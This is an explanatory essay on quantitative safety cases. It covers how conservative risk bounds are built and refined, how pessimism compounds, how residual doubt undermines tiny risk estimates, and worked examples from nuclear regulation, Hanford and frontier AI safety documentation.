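# Refining conservative risk estimates in quantitative safety cases, and keeping the revisions honest

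## What a quantitative safety case is and how its risk figure is revised

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators, aircraft makers and developers of self-driving cars write them, usually before a large decision such as whether to build, license or deploy. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective the system must meet, the arguments that it meets that objective, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, or the conditions in which the argument holds. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. The burden of proof is on the developer,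 since the system counts as unsafe until the argument is persuasive.

A safety case is quantitative when its objective is a numerical acceptance threshold, the level of risk below which the developer may use the system. Purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues use a chance of less than one in ten million a year that an AI system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument has to include an estimate of the actual risk and show that it falls below the threshold. The verdict is the conclusion that the risk is or is not acceptable.

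Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Assurance in industries such as energy and transport had traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach did not push companies to assess the safety of their own systems thoroughly. A safety case makes the company responsible for that assessment, so the party arguing for the system is usually the party that wants to run it. When this goes badly, the result is what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do.

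### Conservative bounds and best estimates

A conservative bound is a risk figure meant to be higher than the true risk. A best estimate is meant to match the true risk, so it is as likely to be too high as too low, and it comes with a statement of its uncertainty. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by and for British nuclear operators, gives the example of a worker caught in an accident. The best estimate of the worker's radiation dose might be 15 millisieverts, and the conservative figure 60.

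The Forum notes that engineers use "best estimate" for the mean, the median and the most frequent value alike. The choice hardly matters in a symmetrical distribution, but safety data are often lopsided. In one set of 10,000 waste consignments, the average radioactivity was 0.3 gigabecquerels and the highest was 29. The Forum prefers the mean, which rises when the tail of bad cases grows longer. The definition above corresponds to the median, which can stay the same as the tail grows, so a best estimate without its uncertainty is of little use in a safety case.

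The Forum gives uncertainty and convenience as the two reasons for starting with a high estimate. If nobody knows how radioactive a liquid is, an analyst may assume a high value to allow for the uncertainty. If a building holds many sealed radioactive sources of different strengths, an analyst may treat every one as the strongest because one calculation is less work than many. Removing pessimism adopted for convenience takes only the work the analyst originally saved, whereas removing pessimism that covers real ignorance requires new knowledge. The Forum adds that authors do not always make clear which kind of pessimism they have used, or that they have used any.

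### The refinement cycle

Refinement means replacing a pessimistic assumption in a risk estimate with a more realistic one. The developer starts with a pessimistic estimate and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate passes, the analysis can end. If it fails, the developer finds the assumptions that inflate the figure most, gathers evidence on them, replaces them with values the evidence supports, and compares again. This loop ends when the figure passes, or when the developer has no assumptions left that evidence can make less pessimistic and must change the system or abandon it. The stopping rule is whatever determines when the loop ends, whether or not anyone has written it down.

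This example and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to release an AI model that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. The acceptance threshold is 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century. The developer estimates the risk by multiplying four quantities: the number of serious misuse attempts a year, the share of attempts that get past the model's safeguards, the share of those in which the model's help is decisive, and the share of those not stopped by something else, such as the police or an equipment failure.

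| Stage | Attempts a year | Share past safeguards | Share with decisive help | Share nothing else stops | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| After testing the safeguards | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| After studying the model's help | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The first estimate is 0.1, ten times the threshold of 0.01. The developer had no test results for the safeguards and assumed that half of all attempts would get through. Testers then attack the safeguards and succeed about one time in ten, which lowers the estimate to 0.02, still twice the threshold. A study of how much the model helps then suggests that its help is decisive in one case out of twenty instead of one in five. This lowers the estimate to 0.005, and the model passes.

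The model did not change between the first row and the last; refinement lowered only the estimate of its risk. If the developer had instead strengthened the safeguards until only one attempt in ten got through, the second row would look the same, but the risk itself would have fallen.

In the last row, two of the factors are now based on measurements and two are still the original guesses. The product remains a conservative bound only if those two guesses are high enough to cover any error in the measured pair. The margin is also small, because four attempts a year instead of two would raise the result to 0.01, which is no longer below the threshold.

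### Why the cycle is reasonable, and why it invites suspicion

The main argument for working this way is that it saves effort. If a crude figure that overstates the risk passes, a careful one would pass too, and the money for the careful one is better spent elsewhere. But crude figures can overstate the risk enormously. Safety Case Forum members point out that multiplying three inputs, each ten times worse than its best estimate, gives a dose 1,000 times the best estimate. Acting on such a number can also cause harm. An inflated accident risk may lead to extra inspections, which may expose maintenance workers to more radiation over the years than the inspections save.

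One of the Forum's examples shows the cycle working properly, though late. A store held self-heating packages of radioactive material, which a ventilation system kept cool. Assessors asked specialists whether the packages would release radioactivity if the ventilation failed. After four weeks the specialists answered that they could not prove there would be no release, so the assessors assumed there would be one. Several weeks of further analysis led to requirements for another fan on a separate electricity supply with its own generator, strict limits on fan maintenance and a yearly emergency drill, but the calculated risk was still uncomfortably high. Somebody then went back to the specialists, whose first model had left out heat loss by conduction and assumed that nobody would try to restore cooling as the temperature rose. A fuller model showed that no release could reasonably happen.

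The Forum then considers a version of the story in which a release would have had small consequences and the store would have easily met its safety criteria. Nobody would have needed to consult the specialists again, and the false assumption would have stayed in the safety case permanently, labelled as a possible pessimism. This is fine for practical purposes, but it means that whether anyone re-examines an assumption depends on the verdict it produces, not on how doubtful it is.

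The same guide gives an example with a threshold of 20 millisieverts. A calculated dose between 20 and 40 makes it worth looking "intensively" for excess pessimism to remove, while a dose of 19 can stand because "19 is always less than 20". The Forum adds that the refined figure must keep enough pessimism to cover the uncertainty, and that the 19 must come from calculations with considerable and demonstrable pessimism. Still, an analyst who follows this advice will look for errors that make the figure too high whenever it exceeds the threshold, but will have no comparable prompt to look for errors that make a passing figure too low.

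How much this matters depends on how often errors of the second sort occur. The Forum considers them rarer, and thinks that when they occur, excess pessimism elsewhere in the calculation usually offsets them. If so, reopening only the failing figures mostly removes excess pessimism. That judgement seems fair for a mature industry with decades of operating records. But the Forum makes an exception for novel technology, where it sees a higher risk of assumptions that are not pessimistic enough, and frontier AI surely falls under that exception. Even in familiar plants, the excess pessimism is limited. The Forum describes safety cases in which engineers answer one unexpected problem after another by pointing to the same pessimistic assumption, until they have used up its margin and the overall argument has become optimistic.

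### Fraud, motivated revision and honest correction

Three different histories could lie behind the 0.005 in the invented example.

Fraud means someone presented a figure they knew to be false. For example, a developer might report a result for a safeguard test that nobody ran, or report that testers got through the safeguards one time in ten when they got through four times in ten.

Motivated revision is revision in which the desired verdict influences what gets examined, how deeply, or when the work stops, whether or not anyone intends it. Here the test and the study are real, every sentence in the safety case is true, and everyone who worked on it may sincerely believe the verdict. But the developer chose to revise those two factors because they looked likely to fall, and stopped on the day the product dropped below 0.01. Nobody examined the number of attempts. Doing so might have turned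 up evidence for six a year, which would have raised the result to 0.015 and caused the model to fail.

A correction is honest if the evidence justifies it and the developer would have made it even if it had moved the verdict the other way. For example, the developer checks all four factors with similar care, finds that two were far too high and the other two hold up, and reports 0.005.

The final number is the same in all three histories, because a product of four factors does not show how the developer arrived at them. Knowing whether the number is accurate would not distinguish the histories either, since a developer can stop at the first passing figure and happen to be right, or check everything honestly and still be wrong. To tell the histories apart, a reviewer needs to know which assumptions the developer reopened and which they left alone, what they found that would have raised the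 figure, and why they stopped when they did.

A revised risk figure does not show whether the person who revised it was being deceitful, wanted to be finished or misjudged the risk. Safety Case Forum guidance gives a real example. A safety case author learned that a facility had had two fires in the previous ten years, argued that the operators had since taken steps to prevent fires, and entered a frequency of one in 10,000 years. The record suggested one in five years, so the revision cut the figure by a factor of 2,000. The Forum treats this as a failure to learn from experience and offers no view on the author's motives.

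### How far AI developers use safety cases

The method is still new in AI. In 2024 the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, set out its plans in *Safety cases at AISI*. The institute said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, and proposed sketches instead. Its *Safety Cases* page lists the work that followed between December 2024 and June 2025, including a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks and an example case for safeguards against misuse. Companies first adopted a broader document, the safety framework, which sets out how a developer will manage risk across all its models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with one, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic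 and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in theirs.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI goes further in one respect by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", conceding that its present documents fall short of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced.

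Few of these documents contain a calculation like the one in the table. Feakins and colleagues find that the vast majority of safety case analyses for frontier AI are qualitative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its main claims in words, calling expected harm from one source "low" and a certain kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely". The numbers that do appear in such documents may not measure anything definite. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample verdict in which a risk score of 0.18 passes because the organisation's threshold is 0.25, but neither number has a unit of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a provider that scores risks from 1 to 64. In the provider's example, safeguards reduce a score from 49 to 5, but the provider doesn't explain how it reached either score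 or why 5 is acceptable.

Part of the reason is that the inputs are missing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm and an explicit model of how the harm would come about, much as in the invented example. Expert estimates of how much an AI model helps an attacker at each stage of the work are a key input for biological weapons, but they are lacking. This help is close to the third factor in the table, whose revision brought the AI model under the threshold.

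A team can revise a risk estimate stated in words in the same way as a numerical one. It might first judge a risk to be moderate, re-examine the safeguards and then call the risk low. But a reviewer has no factors to check and can't see how close the first judgement was to passing.

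## Making the first pessimistic estimate

A developer who wants the first estimate to be higher than the true risk can build pessimism into it at several points. The choice of points determines how far refinement can lower the estimate and which errors the refined estimate still covers.

### Ways of being pessimistic

The simplest way to make a pessimistic estimate is to give an uncertain quantity its worst possible value. Some quantities have a firm limit. For example, a share cannot exceed 1, and a store cannot release more material than it holds. Many quantities have no such limit, and the Safety Case Forum points out that a maximum means almost nothing when a distribution has a long upper tail. Analysts may then use the highest value measured so far, but later samples may exceed it. Worst cases can also be very unrealistic. One British nuclear operator routinely calculated both a worst-case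 and a best-estimate dose, and for radioactive material taken into the body the two differed by a factor of around 200. A review then found the best estimates pessimistic enough to serve as conservative figures themselves.

A high percentile is a less pessimistic choice. The 95th percentile of a quantity is the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. In the waste consignments mentioned earlier, the 90th percentile of radioactivity was 2.0 gigabecquerels and the 99th was 3.4. The 90th percentile is more than six times the average, but one consignment in ten exceeds it, a few by a wide margin. The Forum suggests treating the top 1% as a separate case with its own probability, and perhaps its own safeguards.

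Analysts can also leave safeguards out of the calculation. An estimate of the dose from an accident may ignore the vessel and walls around the radioactive material, because showing that they would hold takes engineering work. This pessimism is easy to find and remove later, since the analyst only has to put the safeguard back and show that it works.

Assumptions about dependence are harder to spot. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. If whatever defeats one always defeats the other, both fail together once in 100 demands. That is the highest figure possible, because two safeguards cannot fail together more often than either fails alone. A cautious analyst who knows nothing about how the failures are connected would therefore use one in 100. It is easy to assume independence without noticing, because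 multiplying the two failure rates already assumes it.

Tests without failures also provide an upper bound on the failure probability. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure probability were 3/n or more, n trials would pass without a failure at most one time in 20. So 300 failure-free trials support a bound of 1% at 95% confidence, and a bound of one in 10,000 requires 30,000. One failure among the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

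This bound is pessimistic because there is little data. A system that never fails still gets a bound of about 10% if the developer tests it only 30 times, and more testing is a legitimate way to lower it. But the trials have to be independent and resemble real use. If testers try 300 small variations of one attack on an AI model, that is closer to one independent trial than to 300, and a real attacker may try a different attack.

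### How pessimism compounds

Many risk estimates multiply several factors. An analyst who is moderately pessimistic about every factor ends up extremely pessimistic about the product, because the true risk reaches that level only if nearly every factor is as bad as assumed.

The effect is easy to calculate for lognormal factors. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm is normally distributed, and analysts often use this distribution for quantities that cannot be negative and have a long upper tail. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. If n independent lognormal factors have logarithms with the same standard deviation, σ, then setting every factor at its 95th percentile puts the logarithm of the product 1.645nσ above its median. But the standard deviation of that logarithm is only σ√n, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent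 quantities with equal standard deviations grows with the square root of their number. The logarithm of the product is therefore 1.645√n standard deviations above its median, which puts the product at percentile Φ(1.645√n), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile.

The last two columns of this table compare the analyst's product with the product's true 95th percentile. In one, each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, and in the other it is ten times.

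| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Overstatement, threefold spread | Overstatement, tenfold spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | none | none |
| 2 | 99.0% | 1.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 3 | 99.8% | 4 times | 19 times |
| 4 | 99.95% | 9 times | 100 times |

An analyst who multiplies the 95th percentiles of four factors, meaning to leave a 1 in 20 chance of a worse outcome, leaves a chance of only 1 in 2,000. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) gives a worked case with two lognormal failure probabilities. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gave 14 in a million, which was the 99th percentile of the product. The product's 95th percentile was 3.7 in a million.

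Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, treats the effect analytically and notes that its size depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measures it by percentile and by ratio, as the table does. She applies both measures to simple products and five published simulations, and finds dramatic compounding in some cases and much less in others.

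The cases may vary because pessimistic inputs add less margin when one factor is much more uncertain than the rest, or when the factors are dependent. If the logarithm of one factor has ten times the spread of each of the other three, setting all four at their 95th percentiles puts the product only at about its 98th, because that one factor accounts for almost all of the product's uncertainty. If all the factors rise and fall together, the product of their 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the product. So a developer can't claim a hidden margin just because many inputs are pessimistic.

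Compounding can also override a deliberate policy. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) studied the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land. The Environmental Protection Agency had decided that no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal after a clean-up. But they argued that the agency's guidance then prescribed methods and exposure values that compounded into a much stricter requirement. Removing that excess arguably follows the agency's policy more closely, but people disagree more widely about how cautious chemical regulation should be. *Perils of Prudence* attacks long chains of upper bounds, while *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, in Resources, warns against the rush to abandon conservatism.

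Two simple rules limit compounding. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, proposes using the mean of each factor. The Safety Case Forum recommends setting two factors at about their 95th percentile and the rest at their means. For four factors with the tenfold spread in the table, Jamali's rule puts the product at about the 92nd percentile, and the Forum's puts it at about the 99th. The Forum's product is seven times the true 95th percentile, compared with 100 times when all four factors are set at their 95th percentiles.

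### What excess pessimism costs

An inflated estimate does harm mainly when people build things and plan work around it, rather than only comparing it with a threshold. At one nuclear site described by the Safety Case Forum, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep people out whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working properly, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trigger it.

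Excess pessimism can also create hazards. Designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. The tank ran too cold, so the operators shut down two coils and wrote an instruction for restarting them. Safety reviewers later realised that radioactive liquid could leak into an idle coil and flow out past the shielding when someone restarted the coil. The operators withdrew the instruction before anyone encountered unusual radiation.

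Pessimistic estimates can also cause delays. Planners at another site based the dose on the most radioactive package in a store, so they thought they needed a robot to move the packages out as part of a security improvement. Looking at the whole range of packages showed that workers could safely move them by hand, and the improvement happened significantly earlier. An unnecessarily complicated safety case can also postpone the dismantling of an old plant, which leaves the hazard in place for longer. The Forum also lists higher production costs and a loss of credibility with the people who have to use the safety case. These examples come from the industry that bears the consequences of the pessimism, and the Forum doesn't estimate their overall size.

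### When pessimism makes a comparison optimistic

Pessimism can make part of the risk look smaller than it is. El-Shanawany shows this with "time at risk" arguments, in which an operator justifies a temporary increase in risk on the grounds that it is brief. In his example, a system has two independent safety barriers that must both fail for an accident to happen, and the operator occasionally takes one out of service for maintenance.

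| | Conservative figures | Best estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a barrier fails when needed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the system fails, both barriers in service | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that the system fails, one barrier out of service | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Increase in risk during maintenance | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of yearly risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 12% | 58% |
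| Share of yearly risk from 4 days of maintenance | 53% | 92% |

Every failure probability in the conservative column is higher than the best estimate, so the column still gives an upper bound on the total risk. But removing a barrier that fails once in 100 demands multiplies the risk by 100, while removing one that fails once in 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000. Understating a barrier's reliability therefore understates how much its removal multiplies the risk. A manager reading the conservative column would conclude that 12 hours of maintenance adds little to the year's risk, when on the best estimates it accounts for most of it.

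The numbers are hypothetical, and El-Shanawany leaves out common causes that could disable both barriers. If such causes were frequent, the second barrier would add less protection and removing it would matter less. But the basic distortion doesn't depend on maintenance. When a developer refines some factors and leaves others pessimistic, a ranking of the largest contributors to risk partly reflects which factors the developer refined.

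El-Shanawany recommends best estimates with explicit uncertainty instead. He suggests that analysts resist them because a best estimate invites criticism from both sides, while they can nearly always find a conservative number that few people would challenge. He also thinks that pessimism about known accident sequences encourages people to believe they have allowed for the unknown ones. By his count, the world's reactors had suffered at least three severe accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. He concedes that this is a crude comparison, because sites differ and designs have improved, but takes it as a strong sign that risk models may be missing significant contributors to risk.

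### How a bound can fail to bound

The 99.95% in the four-factor example rests on the assumptions that the risk is the product of those four factors and that the analyst has judged their spreads correctly, and either could be wrong. Shlyakhter (1994, *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*) compared past physical measurements, population forecasts and energy forecasts with what later turned out to be true, and found that experts had underestimated their own uncertainty. He models the large errors with an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks much more slowly than a normal distribution's. A percentile as extreme as 99.95% depends heavily on the shape of the tail.

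Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how much such doubt can matter. Suppose an expert has to judge how likely a safety system is to fail when called upon. The expert is unwilling to describe a whole distribution of beliefs, but will say that the failure probability is at most y, with doubt x that it is higher. The expert's overall probability of failure on the next demand then depends on where the belief lies within those two ranges. In the worst case:

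- The expert's confidence, 1 − x, all sits at the top of the permitted range, where the failure probability is y. This contributes (1 − x)y.
- The doubt, x, all sits at certain failure, where the failure probability is 1. This contributes x.

The total is (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy, where y is the bound and x is the residual doubt, the probability that the argument behind the bound is wrong.

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, the total is about 0.0101. Refining y to 0.00001 lowers the total only to about 0.0100, because nearly all of it is x, the doubt about the argument. Halving x would lower the total to about 0.0051. In the invented misuse example, a residual doubt of 1% would raise the final estimate from 0.005 to about 0.015 in the worst case, above the threshold of 0.01.

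Engineers often respond to doubt by aiming for a stronger claim than they need. If they need a failure probability below one in 1,000, they look for good evidence that it is below one in 10,000. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that in the worst case this works only if the engineers are 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. If they need one in 100,000, their confidence has to exceed 99.999%, which Bloomfield and colleagues doubt any real expert would express or anyone else would believe.

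It is very pessimistic to assume that a system is certain to fail if the claim about it is wrong, because the system may be only slightly worse than claimed. If the developer could show that the claim of 0.0001 was never wrong by more than a factor of 100, 1% doubt would raise the overall failure probability to only about 0.0002. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such limits are possible but consider them harder to defend. They also report an experiment in which 12 experts judged a safety function. Three had such strong doubts that they gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine, as a group, were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, yet the mean of their beliefs was 0.01. Even without the worst-case assumption, a small chance that the system is bad can account for most of the average.

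Realistic testing can reduce the doubt itself. Take x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001 again, and suppose the system then completes 1,000 trials without a failure. A system certain to fail would have failed on the first trial, so the worst case can no longer assume certain failure. The worst remaining assumption is a failure probability of around one in 1,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough to make a clean run plausible. The worst-case total falls from 0.0101 to about 0.0001. This reduction applies only to failures that the trials could have revealed, and doubt remains about whether the trials resemble real use.

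Residual doubt is hard to measure. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain an important part of safety cases, because evidence rarely makes a safety claim certain. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) offer a method for calculating confidence from how a structured argument divides its claims into smaller ones.

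Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried an earlier version of this approach on a fragment of an argument that an AI model could not enable serious cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, and to be 95% confident in its conclusion they needed 99.3% confidence in each. They think developers would struggle to reach that, and a full safety case has many more components. The calculation assumes that every component has to hold and that the doubts are independent, and they note that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. But even 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt, which is far larger than the risk thresholds under discussion for catastrophes.

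### Residual doubt about very small risks

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same idea to risks that could kill billions of people. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A reported risk of one in a billion is only an estimate of P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The formula x + y − xy is the special case where catastrophe is certain if the argument is wrong.

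The flaw could be in the calculation, in the model or in the underlying theory. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the relevant theory but omitted an important contribution from lithium-7 from their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. As evidence of how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Safety arguments about reactors or particle colliders may have a different error rate, but it would have to be extraordinarily low to justify taking a risk estimate of one in a billion at face value.

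One objection is that a flaw in the argument might equally mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate probabilities, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk in their example would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues therefore give a strong reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but no reliable figure to replace it.

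Ord and colleagues' main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a colleague calculated a risk of less than two in a billion for each year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays collide at high energies without destroying stars. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. A more detailed argument usually has more steps, so a refinement that lowers the calculated risk can also increase the chance that the argument contains an error.

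The collider arguments did contain errors. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in 2004 that different versions of the strangelet paper, and Brookhaven's own report, had misstated the probabilities. Ord and colleagues allow that these may have been typesetting mistakes. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper problem. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected calculation gave a risk of less than one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound. The original conclusion survived the correction, so a flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that the risk is higher.

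People feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability, but the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger than this that refining the number further is pointless. Ord and colleagues instead consider the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%, because 6.5 billion lives are at stake. They knew of no substantive argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

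They do praise the way Steven Giddings and Mangano built their published analysis, which contains three arguments in sequence:

- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
- If they did not evaporate, they could endanger the Earth only by rapidly losing their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

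Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, which reduces the remaining doubt in a way that refining a single calculation cannot. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments that share a theory, a data set or an author can fail together, just as safeguards can, and then the second removes much less doubt.

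## Replacing a pessimistic assumption with a realistic model

A developer can make a pessimistic estimate more realistic in six main ways. Each needs different evidence and can introduce an error that the pessimistic estimate did not contain.

| What the developer changes | Evidence that justifies the change | Error it can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| A new measurement replaces an assumed value | Enough samples from the conditions the estimate is about | The samples differ from real conditions |
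| A finer model replaces a crude one | Agreement with experiments that the modellers did not use to adjust the model | The model omits something important |
| The estimate takes credit for a safeguard | Tests of the safeguard in conditions like those of the accident | The accident disables the safeguard, or someone removes it later |
| Failures count as less dependent on one another | Knowledge of what could cause them to happen together | A shared cause that nobody listed |
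| A scenario leaves the calculation | Proof that it cannot happen, or that it adds almost nothing | The proof is wrong and the scenario now counts as zero |
| The safety case covers fewer uses | Limits on use that the developer can enforce | People use the system outside the limits |

Evidence about whether safeguards fail independently is especially hard to collect. For two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands, confirming independence directly would take about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. Engineers usually argue from the design instead, for example by showing that the safeguards have separate power supplies, but this covers only the shared causes they have thought of.

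A risk estimate that relies on a safeguard or on limits on use depends on what people do after the developer finishes the safety case. If a developer argues that an AI model is safe because only vetted customers can use it, the estimate stops being valid when the access rules change.

Removing a scenario is the most drastic change, because nobody then has a reason to look at it again. Never including the scenario has the same effect, but without anyone having argued for leaving it out. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that safety cases are not meant to map every route to harm. The researchers want developers to model the routes separately and feed the results into the safety case.

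### From bounding to realistic analysis at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for American nuclear weapons and stores the radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. In the 1990s its operators knew too little about the tanks' contents, so they relied on bounding assumptions to run them. *Conservatism Reduction, a Win-Win Safety and Operating Strategy* (Babad, Dukelow and colleagues, 2000) describes a programme to replace these assumptions. The programme includes most of the changes in the table.

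Analysts had sorted the waste into groups and represented each group by a "super tank" with the highest concentration of each harmful substance found in that group. A real tank was unlikely to hold all the maximum concentrations at once, so the super tank partly reflected an extreme assumption about dependence between the concentrations. Babad and colleagues think it overstated the consequences of a release by more than a factor of ten. The site also judged the results by guidelines ten times stricter than those at other Hanford facilities. After almost ten years of studying the tanks' contents, the contractor was recalculating the releases from the best available inventories.

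Tests on real waste also indicated that two feared accidents, a fire in organic solvent and a reaction between organic salts and nitrates, were not possible in the tanks "under present storage conditions". The finding is limited to those conditions, which could change because the site planned to retrieve the waste for disposal.

Other changes relied on staff to respond. The site's latest safety analysis had classed the electricity supply as safety equipment, partly because the tanks need ventilation to stop flammable gas building up. Babad and colleagues reply that, in the worst case, the gas would take seven days in one type of tank and 24 days in another to reach a quarter of the concentration at which it can burn. Staff would therefore have time to stop work, restore the ventilation and monitor the gas. This seems reasonable for an ordinary power cut, but an earthquake might cut the power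 and keep staff away from the tanks.

Babad and colleagues also cite about 8,000 tank-years of operation without any of the severe accidents that the safety analysis had classed as "anticipated". By the 3/n rule, this record supports an upper bound on the accident rate of about one in 2,700 tank-years, or one every 15 years across 177 tanks. The record is good evidence against a forecast of frequent accidents, but it can't show that they are rare enough to ignore.

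Cost was an explicit motive for the reanalysis. The responsible office faced demanding legal deadlines and a flat budget, and it began the work expecting to reduce the required controls. Babad and colleagues worked for that office and a contractor, and most of the reanalyses were unfinished when they wrote. The measurements may be sound, and no real tank resembled the super tank, but all 11 accidents and systems on their list were there because the existing treatment looked too strict.

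### Loss-of-coolant accidents and Appendix K

In reactor safety, the American regulator first prescribed the pessimistic assumptions and later set the conditions for replacing them.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps getting hotter from radioactive decay until emergency pumps cover it with water again. The fuel sits in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore limited the hottest point of the cladding to 2200 °F (about 1200 °C).

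Appendix K to the commission's licensing rules prescribed how to calculate this temperature. Among other things, an analyst had to assume that:

- the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power when the pipe broke
- decay heat was 20% higher than in an industry standard of 1971
- the cladding reacted with steam at the rate given by a specified, pessimistic equation
- once a spot on a fuel rod had become too hot for water to wet it, water could not wet it again while the coolant was escaping, even if the calculation predicted that it would.

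The analyst then compared the calculated temperature with the limit. Mendizábal and Pelayo (2008) explain in *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the “Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty” Methodologies* that the result was pessimistic enough that analysts could leave out any statement of uncertainty. They worked for Spain's nuclear regulator, which had to evaluate the newer methods.

Decades of experiments improved the understanding of these accidents, and in 1988 the commission changed the rule. Plants could keep using Appendix K, or use a realistic model if they also calculated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying below the limit. Engineers call the second option "best estimate plus uncertainty". The limit stayed at 2200 °F.

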